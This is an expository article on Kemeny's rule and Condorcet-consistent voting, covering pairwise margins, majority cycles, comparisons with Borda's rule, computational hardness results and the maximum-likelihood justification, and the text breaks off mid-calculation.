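# Kemeny's rule and Condorcet voting: consistency and independence of losing candidates

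## Ballots, pairwise majorities and majority cycles

Kemeny's rule combines many people's rankings of the same candidates into the one collective ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. Voting theory, a field shared by mathematics, economics and political science, compares such methods by their properties. Kemeny's rule belongs to a family of methods that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who held that a candidate who would win a two-way majority vote against each rival ought to win the election. Kemeny's rule always puts such a candidate first.

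With only two candidates, majority rule has virtually every property anyone could ask for, as Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) note in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. With three or more, some reasonable requirements conflict. One is Condorcet's principle. Another is that two groups of voters who separately reach the same result should reach it again when they vote together. Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that no method of choosing a winner from three or more candidates meets both requirements. They also proved that Kemeny's rule meets both if the "result" is a whole ranking rather than just a winner. Explaining why these two findings are compatible requires some definitions.

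### Ranked ballots and margins

On a ranked ballot, a voter lists all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The ballot abc puts *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. Most public elections collect much less information. Under plurality rule, for example, each voter names one favourite, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

Condorcet showed how much voters' lower preferences can matter with an example that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*. Of 60 voters, 23 put *a* first, 19 put *b* first and 18 put *c* first, so *a* wins under plurality. But suppose all of *a*'s supporters prefer *c* to *b*, all of *b*'s supporters prefer *c* to *a*, and 16 of *c*'s supporters prefer *b* to *a*. Then *c*, despite having the fewest first places, beats *a* by 37 votes to 23 and *b* by 41 to 19. The plurality winner, *a*, also loses to *b*, by 35 to 25.

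These two-way votes need no extra election, because the ranked ballots already contain them. For each pair of candidates, one counts how many voters rank the first above the second and how many do the reverse. The difference is the margin:

margin of *x* over *y* = (voters who rank *x* above *y*) − (voters who rank *y* above *x*)

In Condorcet's example, the margin of *c* over *a* is 37 − 23 = 14, and the margin of *a* over *c* is −14. A positive margin of *x* over *y* means that *x* beats *y* head to head, and a margin of zero means that they tie.

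Every voter ranks one candidate in each pair above the other, so the margins in an election are all odd when the number of voters is odd and all even when it is even. A 1953 theorem of McGarvey's, which Brandt and colleagues restate, guarantees that any pattern of margins that are all odd or all even comes from some collection of ranked ballots. Theorists often use this result to specify the margins they want without constructing the ballots.

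### The Condorcet winner, and elections without one

A Condorcet winner is a candidate with a positive margin over every rival. An election has at most one, since two such candidates would have to beat each other. A weak Condorcet winner only has to beat or tie each rival, so there may be several.

One reason to elect the Condorcet winner is stability. If anyone else is elected, a majority of voters would have preferred the Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues argue that such a majority, if coordinated, could overthrow the choice.

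The trouble is that a Condorcet winner may not exist. The following election of 13 voters, which the economist H. Peyton Young used in 1988, will serve as the standard example from here on:

- six voters cast the ballot abc,
- five voters cast bca,
- two voters cast cab.

| Comparison | Voters in favour | Voters against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 8 (six abc, two cab) | 5 (five bca) | 3 |
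| *b* over *c* | 11 (six abc, five bca) | 2 (two cab) | 9 |
| *c* over *a* | 7 (five bca, two cab) | 6 (six abc) | 1 |

So *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, which is called a majority cycle. Every candidate loses to another, so Condorcet's principle gives no winner. The stability argument also fails, because whoever is elected, a majority would rather have someone else. Seven voters prefer *c* to *a*, eight prefer *a* to *b*, and eleven prefer *b* to *c*.

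Each of the 13 ballots is an orderly ranking, but the majorities form a cycle because they consist of different people. Each group of like-minded voters belongs to two of the three majorities and is outvoted in the remaining comparison. Condorcet got his first cycle by keeping the first places of the 60-voter example and changing only the lower ones, so that *a* beat *b* by 33 to 27, *b* beat *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beat *a* by 35 to 25. A plurality count gives the same result for this election as for the earlier one, in which *c* beat both other candidates.

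A Condorcet rule is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. (Much of the literature prefers the term "Condorcet extension".) The definition doesn't specify what to do in a cycle, and theorists have proposed dozens of ways to handle one. Two Condorcet rules, Copeland's rule and the maximin rule, give different results in the 13-voter election. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. Everyone has one win and one loss, so all three tie. The maximin rule elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head margin is highest. The worst margins are −1 for *a*, −3 for *b* and −9 for *c*, so *a* wins.

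### Scoring rules and Borda's rule

A different approach is to give candidates points for their positions on each ballot. A scoring rule fixes the number of points for each place, never giving more for a lower place than for a higher one, and elects the candidate with the largest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Borda's rule, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, spaces the points evenly. With three candidates, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last.

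In the 13-voter election the Borda scores are:

- *a*: six first places and two second places, 12 + 2 = 14
- *b*: five first places and six second places, 10 + 6 = 16
- *c*: two first places and five second places, 4 + 5 = 9

Borda's rule elects *b*, while plurality elects *a*, with six first places against five and two. The outcome depends on how much a second place is worth. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns *s*, then *a* has 6 + 2*s* points and *b* has 5 + 6*s*, so *b* is ahead when *s* is greater than one quarter. Borda's rule is equivalent to setting *s* to one half.

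In *On elections by ballot*, Borda justified the value of one half by arguing that a voter who ranks three candidates gives no sign of placing the middle one closer to the top than to the bottom, so the two steps should count the same. He also proved that, with this even spacing, a candidate's score equals the total number of votes the candidate collects across all the two-way contests. A first place among three gives two votes, one against each rival, and a second place gives one. The table confirms this: *a* collects 8 votes against *b* and 6 against *c*, which makes 14, while *b* collects 5 + 11 = 16 and *c* collects 2 + 7 = 9.

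So the same pairwise table gives both Borda's result and Condorcet's. Borda's rule adds up each candidate's votes across its pairwise contests. Condorcet's principle uses only the winner of each contest, so a victory by one vote counts as much as a landslide. The economist Duncan Black later proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. That is also a Condorcet rule, and in the 13-voter election it elects *b*, while maximin elects *a*. Young and Levenglick found it "somewhat ad hoc" because it does not address the prior question of which properties an election method ought to have, and which methods have them.

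### Borda against Condorcet

Borda and Condorcet both started from the complaint that plurality can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last. Borda's memoir opens with an example of 21 voters, of whom eight put *a* first, seven *b* and six *c*. Plurality elects *a*, although the other 13 voters all prefer both *b* and *c* to *a*. Borda compared *b* and *c* to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. His own rule elects *c* in this example. Condorcet's principle also elects *c*, though Barnett observes that Borda did not remark on this.

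The two approaches part company in an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters:

| Ballot | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Here *a* beats *b* by 41 to 40 and *c* by 60 to 21, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule puts *b* ahead of *a*, by 109 points to 101. So does any other scoring rule that values a first place above a second, because both candidates have 11 last places, but *b* has 39 first places and 31 second places, while *a* has 31 first places and 39 second places.

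A defender of Borda can reply that *b* deserves to win, because *a* beat *b* by only a single vote, while *b* beat *c* by 69 to 12, a wider margin than *a* managed. A defender of Condorcet will answer that how the two fare against *c* has no bearing on which of them the voters prefer, and that a majority prefers *a*, however narrowly. They disagree about what counts as evidence of the group's opinion, which no calculation can settle, and the debate continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who would elect Borda's.

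Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, examined the records of the Paris Academy of Sciences, to which both men belonged, and concluded that they give no evidence of an actual scientific exchange between the two, contrary to the usual story of a debate between founders. Condorcet announced a book on the mathematics of voting at the Academy on 14 July 1784, and Borda read his memoir there a week later. The memoir is often dated 1781 because the Academy printed it in its delayed volume for that year. Borda said that he had presented the ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a trace of that paper in the archives. Condorcet's book, published in 1785, criticises the method of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer", plainly Borda, and no reply survives. Unlike Borda, Condorcet treated votes as fallible judgements and asked which result was most likely to be correct.

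### Choosing a winner and choosing a ranking

So far, the output of an election has been a winner, but it could also be a ranking of all the candidates, which a hiring committee needs if its first choice may decline the job. A choice rule takes the ballots and returns a winner, or several winners if they tie, while a ranking rule returns a ranking of all the candidates, or several rankings if those tie. Young and Levenglick call these "choice functions" and "preference functions", and later authors often put "social" in front of either term.

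Any ranking rule yields a choice rule, which selects every candidate who is top of the ranking, or of one of the tied rankings. For example, sorting the candidates in the 13-voter election by Borda score gives the ranking bac, and its top candidate is the Borda winner *b*. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) extends Condorcet's principle to ranking rules by requiring that every ranking the rule returns has the Condorcet winner, if one exists, in first place.

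For some requirements, however, it matters a great deal whether the output is a winner or a ranking. Young and Levenglick imagine two committees, one of which arrives at abc and the other at acb. The committees then merge, and whatever they agreed on separately must stand. If the output is a winner, they agreed on *a*, so the merged committee has to choose *a*. If the output is a ranking, they agreed on nothing, because abc and acb are different rankings, and the requirement does not constrain the merged committee. This difference makes it possible for Kemeny's rule to meet the requirement as a ranking rule, although no Condorcet rule can meet it as a choice rule.

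### Treating voters and candidates alike

Nearly every result in the subject relies on two fairness conditions. A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike. Voters can then swap ballots without changing the result, so only the number of ballots of each kind matters. A rule is neutral if it treats all candidates alike. If every voter exchanges the names *a* and *b* on the ballot, then *a* and *b* change places in the result and nothing else changes.

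Real institutions deliberately break both conditions. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, mention the United Nations Security Council, which does not treat its voters alike because five permanent members hold a veto. Their other example is constitutional amendments that need a supermajority, which favours the existing text over the proposed one. Both conditions are hard to object to when voters are electing a person from a list of equals.

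Anonymity and neutrality together make some ties unavoidable. Suppose three voters cast the ballots abc, bca and cab. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters. An anonymous rule must then give the same result as before, and a neutral rule must rename the candidates in the result in the same way. A choice rule can do both only by declaring all three candidates tied. This is why the definitions above allow for several winners or several rankings. Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, maximin and Kemeny's rule are all anonymous and neutral, so these two conditions give no reason to choose one over another.

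What can separate them is how they behave when the election itself changes, and three questions of that kind will come up repeatedly:

- If two separate electorates reach the same result, does the merged electorate reach it too?
- Can a voter get a worse result by turning up and voting sincerely than by staying at home?
- If a candidate who was not going to win drops out, and every voter keeps the others in the same order, does the winner stay the same?

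## Kemeny's rule: the ranking closest to the ballots

Kemeny's rule measures how far apart two rankings are by their Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings abc and bca disagree about *a* and *b* and about *a* and *c*, but both place *b* above *c*, so their distance is 2. Identical rankings have distance 0. A ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair, so with *m* candidates their distance is *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. For example, abc becomes bca in two swaps, with bac as the intermediate ranking.

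Kemeny's rule considers every possible ranking of the candidates and adds up its distances to all the ballots:

total distance of *r* = sum, over all ballots *v*, of the Kendall tau distance between *r* and *v*

A ranking with the smallest total is a Kemeny ranking, and the candidate at its top is a Kemeny winner. If several rankings share the smallest total, the rule returns them all.

### Three ways to compute the same thing

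In the 13-voter election, each voter compares three pairs of candidates, so the ballots contain 39 pairwise votes. A collective ranking's total distance is the number of these votes it disagrees with. It agrees with the rest, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the agreements. If a ranking puts *x* above *y*, the number of votes it agrees with on that pair is the number of voters who rank *x* above *y*, which the pairwise table gives. Kemeny's rule therefore depends only on that table, so two elections with the same table have the same Kemeny rankings even if their ballots differ.

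| Ranking | Agreements on *a*, *b* | Agreements on *a*, *c* | Agreements on *b*, *c* | All agreements | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 8 | 6 | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| bca | 5 | 7 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| bac | 5 | 6 | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| cab | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 22 |
| acb | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| cba | 5 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 25 |

The Kemeny ranking is abc, and *a* wins. Borda's ranking, bac, comes third.

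*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives another form of the rule, which uses margins. Any collective ranking must disagree with at least the smaller side on each pair, which here makes 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 unavoidable disagreements. Each time a ranking goes against a majority, it adds that majority's margin to this total. The ranking abc goes against only the majority for *c* over *a*, whose margin is 1, so its total is 14. The ranking bca goes against only the majority for *a* over *b*, which adds 3, and cab goes against only the majority for *b* over *c*, which adds 9. The other three rankings each go against two majorities.

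When three candidates form a cycle, Kemeny's rule ignores the narrowest majority and keeps the other two. Maximin elects the same candidate, because the one with the narrowest defeat ranks first once that defeat is ignored. With more candidates, one pair can belong to many cycles, so ignoring the narrowest majority in each cycle separately may not give the ranking closest to the ballots.

### Why a Condorcet winner comes first

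Young and Levenglick show that the rule respects Condorcet's principle by considering adjacent candidates. Suppose a ranking places *y* directly above *x*, although *x* beats *y*. Swapping the two leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. The new ranking gains an agreement from each voter who prefers *x* to *y* and loses one from each voter who prefers *y* to *x*, so its total rises by the margin of *x* over *y*. The original ranking did not have the most agreements, so it was not a Kemeny ranking. Therefore, no candidate in a Kemeny ranking is directly below one it beats.

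A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it must come first in any Kemeny ranking. If it were lower, swapping it with the candidate directly above would bring the ranking closer to the ballots. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival, must come last. If neighbours *x* and *y* tie, swapping them doesn't change the ranking's distance from the ballots, so either both versions are Kemeny rankings or neither is. A weak Condorcet winner, which beats or ties every rival, can therefore move up a Kemeny ranking one place at a time until it is first, and the result is still a Kemeny ranking.

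Some Condorcet rules can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate head-to-head. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each by 9 votes, while *d* loses to all three by 1 vote. Some set of ballots produces these margins because they are all odd. Maximin elects *d* because its worst defeat is the smallest, whereas Kemeny's rule ranks *d* last.

The same argument applies to groups of candidates. Suppose the candidates fall into groups such that everyone in an earlier group beats everyone in a later one. If a ranking doesn't keep the groups in order, it places some member of a later group directly above a member of an earlier one, and swapping the two would bring it closer to the ballots. Every Kemeny ranking therefore keeps the groups in order. This means one can rank each group separately and join the results. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient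 space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, credit this extended Condorcet criterion to Truchon.

None of this protects a majority between candidates who are not neighbours. In the 13-voter election, *a* finishes above *c*, although *c* beats *a*. With many candidates, much larger majorities can be overruled. Phung and Hamel (2023) proved in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* that with *m* candidates, *x* must finish above *y* if the share of voters who rank *x* above *y* exceeds 1 − 1/*m*. This threshold is two thirds for three candidates and 90 per cent for ten. In the 13-voter election, 11 voters rank *b* above *c*, which is more than two thirds, so *b* had to finish above *c*. The threshold cannot be lowered much, because for any even number of candidates, some election has a majority of 1 − 2/*m* (80 per cent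 for ten candidates) that every Kemeny ranking contradicts.

### Does every pair deserve equal weight?

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in a 1959 article, *Mathematics without Numbers*. According to Young and Levenglick, he wanted a consensus ranking for a group of experts, and he began by asking what conditions a distance between rankings should satisfy. He required the usual geometric conditions, such as the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third ranking is never shorter than the direct route. He added a condition about when one ranking lies between two others, a kind of independence from irrelevant alternatives, and a choice of unit. The only distance that satisfies all of these is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite order.

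An obvious complaint is that this distance treats a disagreement about the top two candidates exactly like a disagreement about the bottom two. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, give the case of a web search engine, whose users care much more about the first results than about the last. They also take up an election that Baldiga and Green devised, with 100 voters:

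- 49 voters cast abc,
- 48 voters cast cba,
- three voters cast bca.

Here *b* beats *a* by 51 to 49 and *c* by 52 to 48, so *b* is both the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny winner, even though only three voters rank it first. Gilbert and colleagues propose counting disagreements about the best candidate in larger sets as well as in pairs. If the set of all three candidates is included, the ranking abc has the fewest disagreements, 201, and *a* wins.

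That repair gives up Condorcet's principle, so it will not appeal to anyone who chose Kemeny's rule because of that principle. The search engine example is harder to dismiss, though it concerns the usefulness of the whole list more than the choice of a winner. In their 2023 paper, Phung and Hamel add the practical worry that many voters think hard about a short list of favourites and fill in the rest of the ballot more or less arbitrarily, while Kemeny's rule counts those arbitrary comparisons in full.

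### Median or mean

A distance between rankings can be used to combine ballots in more than one way. For ordinary numbers, the median is the value with the smallest sum of distances to the data, and the mean is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances. Kemeny suggested both for rankings and left the choice open. The median version is now called Kemeny's rule.

The two can elect different candidates. Take five voters, of whom three cast abc and two cast bca.

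| Ranking | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 0 + 2 × 4 = 8 |
| bac | 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 |
| bca | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 12 |

The other three rankings do worse on both counts. The median is abc and the mean is bac, so the mean ranks *b* first even though *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating both rivals by three votes to two. In Young and Levenglick's own example, too, the median puts the Condorcet winner first, while the mean agrees with Borda's rule. They preferred the median for this reason, and they remark that Kemeny never mentioned that it respects Condorcet's principle.

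Their reason will persuade only those who already accept the principle. Someone who wants a compromise may well prefer bac, which is one swap away from every ballot. The median gives the three voters the ranking they asked for and leaves the other two at distance 2. Whenever more than half the voters cast the same ballot, that ballot agrees with every pairwise majority and is the only Kemeny ranking, whatever the other ballots are. The squared version now has axioms of its own, and Peters describes it as behaving somewhat like an average. In the 13-voter election, both versions choose abc, though the squared version does so narrowly, with a sum of squares of 28 for abc and 29 for bac.

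The difference between a "median" and a "mean" matters less here than the words suggest, because Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, showed that Kemeny's rule is also a mean in a different sense. He represents each ranking as a point with one coordinate for each pair of candidates. The coordinate is +1 if the ranking has the pair in a chosen order and −1 if it has the reverse. If the chosen orders are *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, the ranking abc becomes (+1, +1, −1). The six rankings of three candidates are six of the eight corners of a cube, and the other two corners, (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), are the two possible cycles.

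Averaging the points of the 13 ballots gives (3/13, 9/13, 1/13), which is the margins divided by the number of voters. The corner nearest to this average is (+1, +1, +1), which represents the majority cycle. The nearest corner that represents a ranking is (+1, +1, −1), or abc. Zwicker proved that a Kemeny ranking is always one whose corner is closest to the average ballot in straight-line distance, among the corners that represent rankings.

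This is because the points for two rankings that disagree on *k* pairs differ by 2 in *k* coordinates, so the squared straight-line distance between them is 4*k*. The sum of squared straight-line distances is therefore 4 times the sum of Kendall tau distances. The corner with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points is the one nearest to their average. Whether the rule counts as a median or a mean depends on which distance one starts from, so the case for it has to rest on its properties. It satisfies Condorcet's principle, it is consistent when electorates merge, and there is a statistical argument that it finds the ranking most likely to be correct.

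### The cost of finding the ranking

With *m* candidates there are *m*! = *m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings. Five candidates have 120, which a computer can check instantly, so computation is no obstacle in most public elections. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Lists of twenty or more items are common when combining search results, university rankings or laboratory measurements of genes.

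Gilbert and colleagues give a method that is much faster than trying every ranking. It works for their rule, which has Kemeny's as a special case, and finds the best ranking of each set of candidates, starting with the smallest sets. For each set, it tries every member in first place. Putting *x* first adds one disagreement for every voter and every other member of the set whom that voter ranks above *x*, and the best ranking of the remaining members is already known from the previous step. In the 13-voter election, putting *a* first adds 5 + 7 = 12 disagreements, and the best order of *b* and *c* adds 2 more, for a total of 14. Starting with *b* gives 10 + 6 = 16, and starting with *c* gives 17 + 5 = 22. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets, which is manageable, but each extra candidate doubles the number, so the method is impractical for long lists.

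Probably no method avoids this kind of growth in every case. To see why, suppose we draw an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever *x* beats *y*, and label it with the margin. A ranking corresponds to reversing some arrows so that no cycles remain, and a Kemeny ranking reverses arrows with the smallest total margin. Finding one is known as the weighted feedback arc set problem. Conversely, McGarvey's theorem supplies ballots that produce any given network of arrows, with every margin equal to 2. A fast method for Kemeny's rule would therefore also be a fast method for removing the cycles from any network by reversing as few arrows as possible, which is an NP-hard problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick reached this conclusion for Kemeny's rule in 1989.

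Checking an answer is also hard. Anyone can refute a proposed ranking by showing a better one, but there is no known short proof that no better one exists. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, showed that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. The difficulty of checking is a bigger problem for an election authority than the long computation, because losing candidates will want to verify the result.

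The problem of deciding whether a particular candidate wins belongs to a class called Θ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems that one could solve quickly with an imaginary device that answers NP questions, if one submitted all the questions together. For Kemeny's rule, one would ask two questions for every possible value of *t*: "Is there a ranking with a total distance of at most *t*?" and "Is there such a ranking with *a* on top?" Candidate *a* wins if the smallest *t* with a positive answer is the same for both. As *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* reports, Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that the problem is complete for this class, which means it is as hard as any other problem in the class.

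### Hard with three voters

Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with few voters. With one voter, the Kemeny ranking is that voter's ballot. With two, both ballots are Kemeny rankings, because any pair on which they disagree adds one disagreement in either order. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard with four voters and with any larger even number. Hardness for odd numbers took longer to prove. An odd number of voters rules out ties, so there must be an arrow between every two candidates, which leaves less freedom to build a difficult case. In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, Bachmeier, Brandt, Geist and colleagues (2017) established hardness for seven voters or more, which left the cases of three and five voters open.

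Two papers of July 2026 independently settled the question by proving that finding the Kemeny ranking is hard with three voters. It is therefore also hard with five, since adding two exactly opposite ballots leaves every margin unchanged. Both proofs start from a problem known to be hard, that of dividing the points of a network into a left and a right side so that as many links as possible cross between them. In Peters's version, each point becomes six blocks of candidates whose majorities leave exactly two orders with the least disagreement with the ballots, one for "left" and one for "right". Each link becomes two further candidates, whose best positions produce less disagreement when the ends of the link lie on opposite sides. Anyone who could find the Kemeny ranking could therefore read the best division from it.

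GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an AI model from OpenAI, found Peters's construction. It produced a proof for five voters after nearly seven hours of working on its own, and later one for three voters in about four more hours. Peters simplified the result with help from that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He reports that the same approach shows the squared version of the rule is hard with three voters, so choosing the mean would not make the ranking easier to compute.

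Madarasi (2026) gave the other proof in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Madarasi also showed that with three voters, deciding who wins is still Θ₂ᵖ-complete and checking a given ranking is coNP-complete, even if every pair of candidates splits the voters two to one.

Madarasi also found where the problem becomes easy. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair of candidates, the majorities cannot form a cycle. A ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so those majorities have at most two thirds of the votes on average. When no pair ties, any longer cycle contains a three-way one. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking. If the smallest majority allowed is two thirds or less, some cases are hard.

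Kemeny's rule can also become easy to compute when voters' preferences follow a certain pattern. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys the best-known example, single-peaked preferences. The candidates lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and voters prefer those closer to their favourite. Majority cycles then cannot occur, so the majority preferences again determine the ranking. But Peters cites a proof that Kemeny's rule is still hard to compute when voters and candidates are points on a plane and voters prefer whoever is nearer.

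### Approximate and exact answers

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) collects several guaranteed limits on how far some simple methods can exceed the minimum total distance. Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by their number of head-to-head wins, gives a total distance at most four times the minimum. Borda's rule, which ranks them by total pairwise votes, gives at most five times the minimum.

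A better guarantee comes from Spearman's footrule, a distance that adds up how many places each candidate moves between two rankings. It is never smaller than the Kendall tau distance and never more than twice as large. Let *f* be a ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots, which a computer can find quickly, and let *k* be a Kemeny ranking. Then

Kendall total of *f* ≤ footrule total of *f* ≤ footrule total of *k* ≤ 2 × Kendall total of *k*

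so *f* is at most twice as far from the ballots as the best ranking.

These are worst-case figures, and actual results are often much closer to the minimum. In the 13-voter election, Borda's ranking has a total distance of 17, compared with the minimum of 14, but it elects *b* instead of *a*. A ranking can be nearly optimal in total distance and still put the wrong candidate first. Of the methods above, only Copeland's is sure to put a Condorcet winner first. An approximation may serve well for merging search results, but using one to elect a president amounts to using a different voting rule.

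Exact methods usually use a general-purpose optimiser. Each pair of candidates *x* and *y* has a variable that equals 1 if *x* is ranked above *y* and 0 otherwise, and constraints forbid every three-way cycle. According to Phung and Hamel's 2025 paper, commercial software becomes slow and erratic on this formulation from about 100 candidates, so they first settle as many pairs as possible. Suppose a ranking has *y* above *x*, with other candidates in between. Moving *x* to just above *y*, or *y* to just below *x*, would reverse the pair. If the margin of *x* over *y* is so large that at least one of these moves must improve the ranking, whichever candidates are in between, then every Kemeny ranking has *x* above *y*. Each settled pair limits which candidates can be between others, which helps to settle more pairs. The candidates then often separate into blocks that the optimiser can rank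 one at a time.

On artificial elections with 100 candidates and moderately scattered ballots, this preparation made the optimiser between 100 and 1,000 times faster on average. When the ballots were almost random, it made the optimiser at most about six times faster. Phung and Hamel also used a laptop to run the method on all the complete, tie-free rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. It solved all but four of the data sets within 300 seconds each. In those four, the extended Condorcet criterion alone left a block of more than 200 candidates.

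For elections with 500 candidates and ten voters, Phung and Hamel tested only the preparation. For moderately scattered ballots, it reduced the largest block from about 206 candidates to about 30. For ballots closer to random, it settled the order of nearly 95 per cent of the pairs, but the largest block still contained almost all 500 candidates.

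## The statistical argument: the ranking most likely to be correct

Condorcet's view of votes as fallible judgements assumes that one answer is correct and that voters disagree because some are mistaken. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives examples where this makes sense. Jurors all want to convict only the guilty, and the members of a central bank's board may share a goal while disagreeing about whether higher interest rates will achieve it.

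With two options, this view leads to majority rule. Suppose each of 100 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better option, and *a* gets 55 votes to *b*'s 45. Then 55 voters were right if *a* is better, but only 45 if *b* is better. This makes the vote (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if *a* is better as if *b* is. The maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis under which the observed data are most probable. If all the hypotheses seemed equally probable before the vote, it is also the one most likely to be true.

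### The likelihood of a ranking

Condorcet's 1785 model for more than two candidates assumes a true ranking that nobody can observe. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and gets each comparison right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. The judgements are independent across voters and across pairs.

Suppose the true ranking in the 13-voter election is abc. Then eight voters were right about *a* and *b* and five were wrong, six were right about *a* and *c* and seven were wrong, and eleven were right about *b* and *c* and two were wrong. The probability of these judgements is

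*p*⁸(1 − *p*)⁵ × *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁷ × *p*¹¹(1 − *p*)² = *p*²⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁴

The exponents are the 25 agreements and 14 disagreements that Kemeny's rule counts for abc. For bca, the same calculation gives *p*²³(1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is smaller. Each extra disagreement replaces a factor of *p* with 1 − *p*, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements has the highest likelihood for every *p* above one half. A Kemeny ranking is therefore a maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking, and finding it doesn't require knowing how accurate the voters are.

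The most likely ranking may still be quite uncertain. If *p* is 0.6 and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, abc has a 55 per cent chance of being correct, bca 24 per cent and bac 16 per cent.

### What Condorcet meant by deleting majorities

For three candidates, Condorcet's instruction is clear and matches Kemeny's rule. In a passage that Brandt and colleagues translate, he resolves a cycle by keeping the two largest majorities. In his own 60-voter example, he would therefore drop the majority for *a* over *b*. This gives the ranking bca, which has 104 agreements, compared with 100 for abc.

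For four or more candidates, Condorcet said to delete the weakest majorities one after another and adopt what remains. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, used an election with 25 voters to show the difficulty with this method. Each entry in this table is the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 12 | 15 | 17 |
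| *b* | 13 | – | 16 | 11 |
| *c* | 10 | 9 | – | 18 |
| *d* | 8 | 14 | 7 | – |

Here *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, and *d* beats *b*. The weakest majority is for *b* over *a*, by 13 to 12, but deleting it leaves this cycle intact. The next weakest is for *d* over *b*, by 14 to 11. Deleting that too removes the cycle, but the remaining majorities don't determine whether *a* or *b* comes first.

Reversing the two majorities instead of deleting them gives abcd, which agrees with 12 + 15 + 17 + 16 + 11 + 18 = 89 pairwise votes. But every cycle in this election includes the majority for *d* over *b*, so reversing that one alone is enough to remove the cycles. This gives bacd, which agrees with 90 votes and is therefore more likely to be correct.

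In 1988 Young read Condorcet charitably, as having the right rule but describing it badly. Condorcet was looking for the most probable consistent set of judgements, and finding it requires reversing the majorities with the smallest combined margin. In 1994 Young was less generous, writing that beyond three candidates Condorcet "seems to have become confused". Condorcet's aim supports the 1988 reading, but his instructions, taken literally, do not produce the most probable ranking.

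### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best candidate

The candidate at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best, as another of Condorcet's examples with 60 voters shows. In this example, *b* beats *a* by 37 to 23, and *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 31 to 29. There is no cycle, and *c* is the Condorcet winner.

| Ranking | cba | bca | bac | cab | acb | abc |
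|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements, out of 180 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 85 | 83 | 81 |

The likeliest ranking is cba for every *p* above one half. But *c* is the best candidate if either cba or cab is true, and *b* is the best if either bca or bac is true, so the likelihoods of both rankings count. Let *q* = *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a voter judges a pair correctly. A ranking's likelihood is proportional to *q* raised to its number of agreements, which gives

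- *c* is best: *q*⁹⁹ + *q*⁸⁵
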